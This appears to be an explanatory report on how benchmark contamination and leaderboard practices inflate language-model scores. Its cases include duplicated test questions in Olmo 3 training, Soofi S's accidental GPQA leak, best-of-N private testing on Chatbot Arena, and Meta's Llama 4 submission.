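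To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on copies or reworded versions of half of each benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The third test was MuSR's murder mysteries, in which the model must decide which of two suspects is guilty.

| Training data | Accuracy before (%) | Duplicated half after (%) | Other half after (%) | Related benchmark, before and after (%) |
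|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, same logic in a new story | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP, different solutions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

These contamination rates were high, so the researchers also tried one closer to what they had found in Olmo 3's data. They made four semantic duplicates of each mystery in half of the MuSR set and mixed the resulting 500 into a set of 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the mysteries than the same models did after training on ordinary examples alone.

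The rate was realistic for any one question, but applying it to 125 questions at once made murder mysteries 5% of the training data. Olmo 3's gain was also unstable. It was absent after five passes, and the later gap arose partly because the uncontaminated version got worse.

The study's evidence for gains within a benchmark is much stronger than its evidence that those gains did not spread to related benchmarks. Olmo 3 scored only slightly above chance on TrueDetective, the comparison for MuSR, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was compared with ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions. HumanEval is a much closer match for MBPP, and the gain did spread to it. Olmo 3 improved by 11.7 points on HumanEval, more than the 7.2 points it gained on unseen MBPP problems.

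Olmo 3 also learned from a stronger model, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step solutions to the training questions. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the MuSR solutions, accuracy after training was about 82% instead of 86% or 87%, so some of the gain came from imitating a better solver.

Training on new mysteries that did not duplicate any test questions, with solutions by the same teacher, would have been a good comparison. Training Olmo 3 on the passages closest to MuSR that were not duplicates hardly changed its accuracy. But Olmo 3's data contained no murder mysteries of this kind, so that result does not show how practice on new ones would have affected accuracy.

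In the heavy-dose MuSR experiment, Olmo 3's accuracy rose as much on the unseen half of the questions as on the duplicated half. The model had apparently learned how to solve this type of puzzle, and remembering particular puzzles added almost nothing. This is close to what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task.

It also helps explain why these gains extended to unseen questions, while those in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment disappeared when the questions were merely reworded. Olmo 3 could already solve two-thirds of the mysteries, and the worked solutions showed it a better way to use abilities it had. MuSR's mysteries also share a structure, since a program generated them all from similar logical outlines, so a method that works on one will often work on others. MATH problems are more varied, and Schaeffer and colleagues' much smaller models could do little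 with a solution except reproduce it.

Wording probably matters less, because exact copies of MuSR mysteries helped as much as rewritten ones on the unseen half. The effect depends heavily on the benchmark, since paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped.

### Rephrased GPQA questions in a released model

In July 2026 the German research consortium behind the language model Soofi S disclosed that it had accidentally trained the model on rephrased test questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that one of their datasets was supposed to contain rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no practice questions, but its whole test set is labeled "train" on Hugging Face. The consortium's software selected data by that label, so the dataset included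 the test questions, rephrased in English and machine-translated into German.

The consortium did not notice the leak during training. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% in the stage that included the leaked questions. The rise did not stand out because the model also gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU in that stage. People outside the consortium found the questions after the release by reading the published training data.

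The original report gave Soofi S a 9.6-point lead on GPQA-Diamond over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). The consortium has withdrawn its GPQA scores and recalculated its averages without them, and Soofi S's English average is now only 0.6 points above Nemotron's. The GPQA lead therefore looks inflated, but measuring the leak's effect would require training a second version of the model without the leaked questions.

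Even without the leak, the dataset would have helped the model on its tests, because it was meant to provide practice for 25 benchmarks. Soofi S scores 2 to 3 points higher than Nemotron on HumanEval and MBPP but 7 points lower on LBPP, a programming test that Droste and colleagues describe as contamination-aware. Practice on the more familiar benchmarks could explain that pattern, although LBPP is also a harder test.

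The consortium now checks each dataset against a list of approved training material, which would have prevented this leak. It also screens its training data for word sequences that appear in its tests. That screen would probably have missed most of the GPQA questions, since the same type of filter caught only about 6% of the CodeForces duplicates in Olmo 3's data.

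## Chatbot Arena and tuning models to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, which university researchers launched in 2023, has no fixed questions and so no test set to leak. Anyone can visit the website, type a request, get answers from two models labelled only A and B, and vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The platform chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The votes feed a public leaderboard. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

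*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) presents live questions as a way to address contamination, because the Arena's users keep submitting new requests and there is no answer key to memorize. By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

Developers can still overfit to the Arena by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best score, or by training on the kinds of requests that Arena users make.

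### How votes become scores

The Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into a ranking. It gives each model m a strength ξₘ and assumes that

P(m beats m′) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξₘ′ − ξₘ))

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Two models don't have to meet directly, because their results against shared opponents link them. The leaderboard then converts the strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings:

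Arena score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × ξ

On this scale, a model with a 17-point lead over another should win about 52% of the votes between them. A 50-point lead corresponds to 57%, and a 100-point lead to 64%.

The method assumes the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. If a developer enters ten versions and withholds the nine lowest scores, the published score is no longer a fair sample.

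### Private testing before release

Singh, Nan and colleagues examined this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 providers. The Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. To count these models, the researchers ran a script that entered about 150 battles a day between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had trained it. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta before its Llama 4 release, ten to Google and seven to Amazon.

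These attributions are approximate, because a model's answer about its origin can be wrong, and two of the 27 produced only one answer naming Meta. Llama 4 came in more than one size, so the 27 may also have included candidates for different products, and fewer than 27 may have been competing for the same place on the leaderboard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* described private testing as an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the system had room for. It did not dispute the count of Meta's versions.

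They also pointed out that they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Cohere's language models compete on the leaderboard, and the company employs several of the study's authors. According to the study, Cohere had never entered private versions before the researchers' experiments. Cohere's position as a competitor is a reason to examine their interpretation closely, but it also gave them data and access that outside researchers would have lacked.

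### How much the best of several versions gains

Suppose a developer enters N identical versions with a true score of μ. Each observed score equals μ plus a random error with standard deviation σ. If F(x) is the chance that one score falls below x, the chance that all N do is F(x)ᴺ, which is smaller. The best score therefore exceeds μ on average:

E[best score] − μ = ∫ [F(x) − F(x)ᴺ] dx = σ × e_N

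The last step assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed. The term e_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.00 for 27.

The error shrinks as votes accumulate. For evenly matched models, it is about 347/√n points after n votes, so getting it down to 10 points takes roughly 1,200 votes.

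| Identical versions tested | Average gain with a 10-point error | Average gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues put the last figure at 17.7 points because their formula, σ√(2 ln N), gives an upper limit rather than the average. LMArena's estimate for 50 tests and 3,000 votes is about 11 points. The disagreement over identical versions is small, because an 11-point advantage over an otherwise equal opponent corresponds to winning 51.6% of votes, and a 17.7-point advantage to winning 52.5%.

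The larger estimates come from a simulation in which the model versions also differ in skill. An early version of the study gave two incompatible results. A summary reported a gain of about 100 points from ten model versions, but the main text reported about 50 points from 20. The appendix supports the 50-point figure, and the researchers' later conference slides don't repeat the 100-point figure.

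LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the variation in skill arbitrarily. The choice does largely determine the result. If the true scores of the versions have a standard deviation of σ_true, the average gain becomes

e_N × √(σ_true² + σ²)

A 50-point gain from 20 versions requires a combined standard deviation of about 27 points. A 100-point gain from ten would require 65.

When versions differ in their true scores, part of the gain from choosing the best scorer would persist in new votes, because Arena voters do prefer that version. Luck accounts for only σ² / (σ_true² + σ²) of the gain, where σ is the measurement error and σ_true is the standard deviation of the true scores. For example, if 27 versions have a σ_true of 20 points and a σ of 10, the best observed score will exceed the average version's true score by about 45 points, of which 9 are luck and 36 reflect voters' preference.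 LMArena similarly argues that any sizeable increase has to come from a better model, and that the purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

This rebuts the claim that the whole gain is a statistical illusion, but the chosen version may still be no better outside the Arena. It could win more votes because it solves more problems or because its style suits the Arena's visitors, and the calculation counts both as skill.

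### The live tests

The researchers also tried the strategy on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the organizers that the models were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

Both scores had a margin of error of about ±20 points. If those are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. LMArena replied that the intervals overlap and that the difference is noise. That is correct, and consistent with the researchers' point that a developer who can hide one of the scores can publish the one that came out higher by chance. On average, the higher of two such scores would overstate the model's true score by about 6 points.

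The second test used two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B that had both done well on Cohere's internal measures. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring one. If versions typically differ this much, the 50-point simulation is plausible and the 100-point figure is much less so. However, one pair is little evidence of what is typical.

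Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many each company could enter. LMArena instead planned to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, and to mark a released model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had received another 2,000 votes.

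Fresh votes would reduce the part of the gain that comes from luck. With 2,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical versions gains about 16 points on average. If the old votes still count, another 2,000 votes would halve that gain to about 8 points. But a developer who tested exactly ten versions would avoid the label and still gain about 12 points by luck before the new votes arrived. The copy of the reply on Arena's newer website still describes these changes as plans.

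### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its Maverick model ranked second on the Arena, but Meta had earned that rank with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the one people could download. The defence that private testing helps developers find and release their best model does not apply here, because the public did not get the version that voters had preferred.

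The best-of-N calculation estimates only the gain from luck, not Meta's actual advantage. Selecting the best of 27 identical versions would have added 20 points or less, but training a version specifically for Arena-style conversation could have added more. Any such gain would persist as more votes came in, because voters really did like the answers.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. If one version scores 80% on mathematics and 60% on programming, and another scores 60% and 80%, a table that reports the better score on each test would show 80% on both, which neither version can achieve.

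LeCun's account comes from inside the company, but he was leaving to found his own startup, and he also called Meta's new AI chief "inexperienced" (Small, 2026, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*). Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier attributed outsiders' failure to reproduce the results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. Such differences could explain some of the mismatches in other tests, but not why Meta had entered a different version of Maverick in the Arena.

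### Access to the Arena's questions

Entering more models also gives a developer more data. Companies that run their own models receive every request the Arena sends to those models, and could train on them. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers can ask for only 20% of the data from their battles.

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Some models also appeared far more often than others. On one day in February 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took part in 34 of the 100 battles the researchers sampled. The highest daily share they found for any model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

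Chiang and colleagues had proposed choosing the pairs of models that would most reduce uncertainty about the ranking. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. That would explain part of the imbalance without any favouritism, but the companies with the best models would still collect the most data.

LMArena also corrected an early claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard. The count had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and including them raised the share to 40.9%. The correction concerns the number of models listed, so it does not contradict the estimate of how much data open models received.

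Old prompts are useful for training because many of them recur. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the Arena had sent to Cohere's models. Removing duplicates within each month reduced the number of prompts by about 20% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Most prompts were new, but they could still resemble earlier ones in subject and style.

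### What training on Arena data teaches

To measure the benefit, the researchers fine-tuned a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters separately on three data mixtures, changing only the share from Arena battles and keeping the amount of training the same. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those from Llama 3.1 8B and picked the better one for each request.

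| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | Accuracy on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. LMArena objected that this is not direct evidence about Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters. The later version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* specifies that the gain was on ArenaHard.

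The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with those from human votes. But two tests can rank models in the same order and still show different gaps between them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent equals a gain of about 200 points, far more than luck could add in the best-of-27 case. An AI judge may exaggerate the difference, however. *Why machines will still not rule the world* cites evidence that such judges favour longer answers and superficial features such as formatting. A model that learned from Arena data to write this way could gain more when GPT-4o is the judge than when people are.

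Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain is specific to the Arena and may be overfitting. MMLU is a poor test of this because there is little reason to expect training on conversations to improve a model's knowledge of academic subjects. The model could have become better at answering people's requests in general without scoring higher on MMLU.

A more informative comparison would use human judges and requests from people who do not visit the Arena, such as office workers or customers of a business. If the improvement carried over, the model would have learned ordinary conversational skills, but if it appeared only on Arena requests, the model would have learned the preferences of one group of users. Some of the gain could well be specific to the Arena, because the site limits the length of requests and its users seem to include many developers who like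 puzzles and programming questions.

If the training data did not include the ArenaHard questions, the experiment is a case of training on the test task, so retesting on new Arena requests would not remove the advantage.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Rather than ban such practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose correcting for it by giving every model the same extra training. They compare the practice to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, so the organizers let everyone do it.

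To estimate the advantage of newer models, they fitted this equation to the results of 56 base models:

A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is the computation used in training, r is the accuracy of random guessing and ε is noise. Below the threshold c_e, a model does no better than guessing, and above it accuracy rises with log C at the rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ measures how much better newer models do than older ones trained with the same computation.

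In this larger version of the study, newer models again outperformed older ones until every model received the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU or 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models gained much more from this training, as we would expect if the newer ones had already trained on similar examples.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested the explanation by creating the advantage deliberately. Using only older models, they trained copies for one pass on the task material. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' leads of 7.3 and 19.1 points. Further training for both groups cut each gap to 0.6 points.

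The correction can change which developer appears to have the best method. Before the correction, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 for the same amount of computation, and the older Pythia models scored no better than chance on MMLU. After equal preparation, the three families followed nearly the same trend. Practice had also made recent progress look larger, and the correction made the improvement in the best accuracy available for a given amount of computation about six times smaller.

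But the original scores partly reflected real ability, since a model that has learned to solve more arithmetic problems can also solve them for its users. The corrected scores estimate how good the models would be if they had all been equally prepared. That may be the better comparison for someone who will train a model further, but someone who will use it unchanged also needs to know how it performs as released.

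Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark during pretraining, before any fine-tuning begins. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the top-scoring 10% of the text for training.

Preparing models equally for a benchmark normally requires suitable training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a way to do this with reinforcement learning at test time instead of a separate training set. The method made models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, more similar, and it preserved the order of models where two benchmarks already gave similar rankings.

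For the Arena, equal preparation would mean training every model on the same sample of conversations before the voting starts. Outside researchers could do this with open-weight models, but they would need the developers' help for most of the leading commercial models. Voters would also be judging modified models instead of the ones people use.
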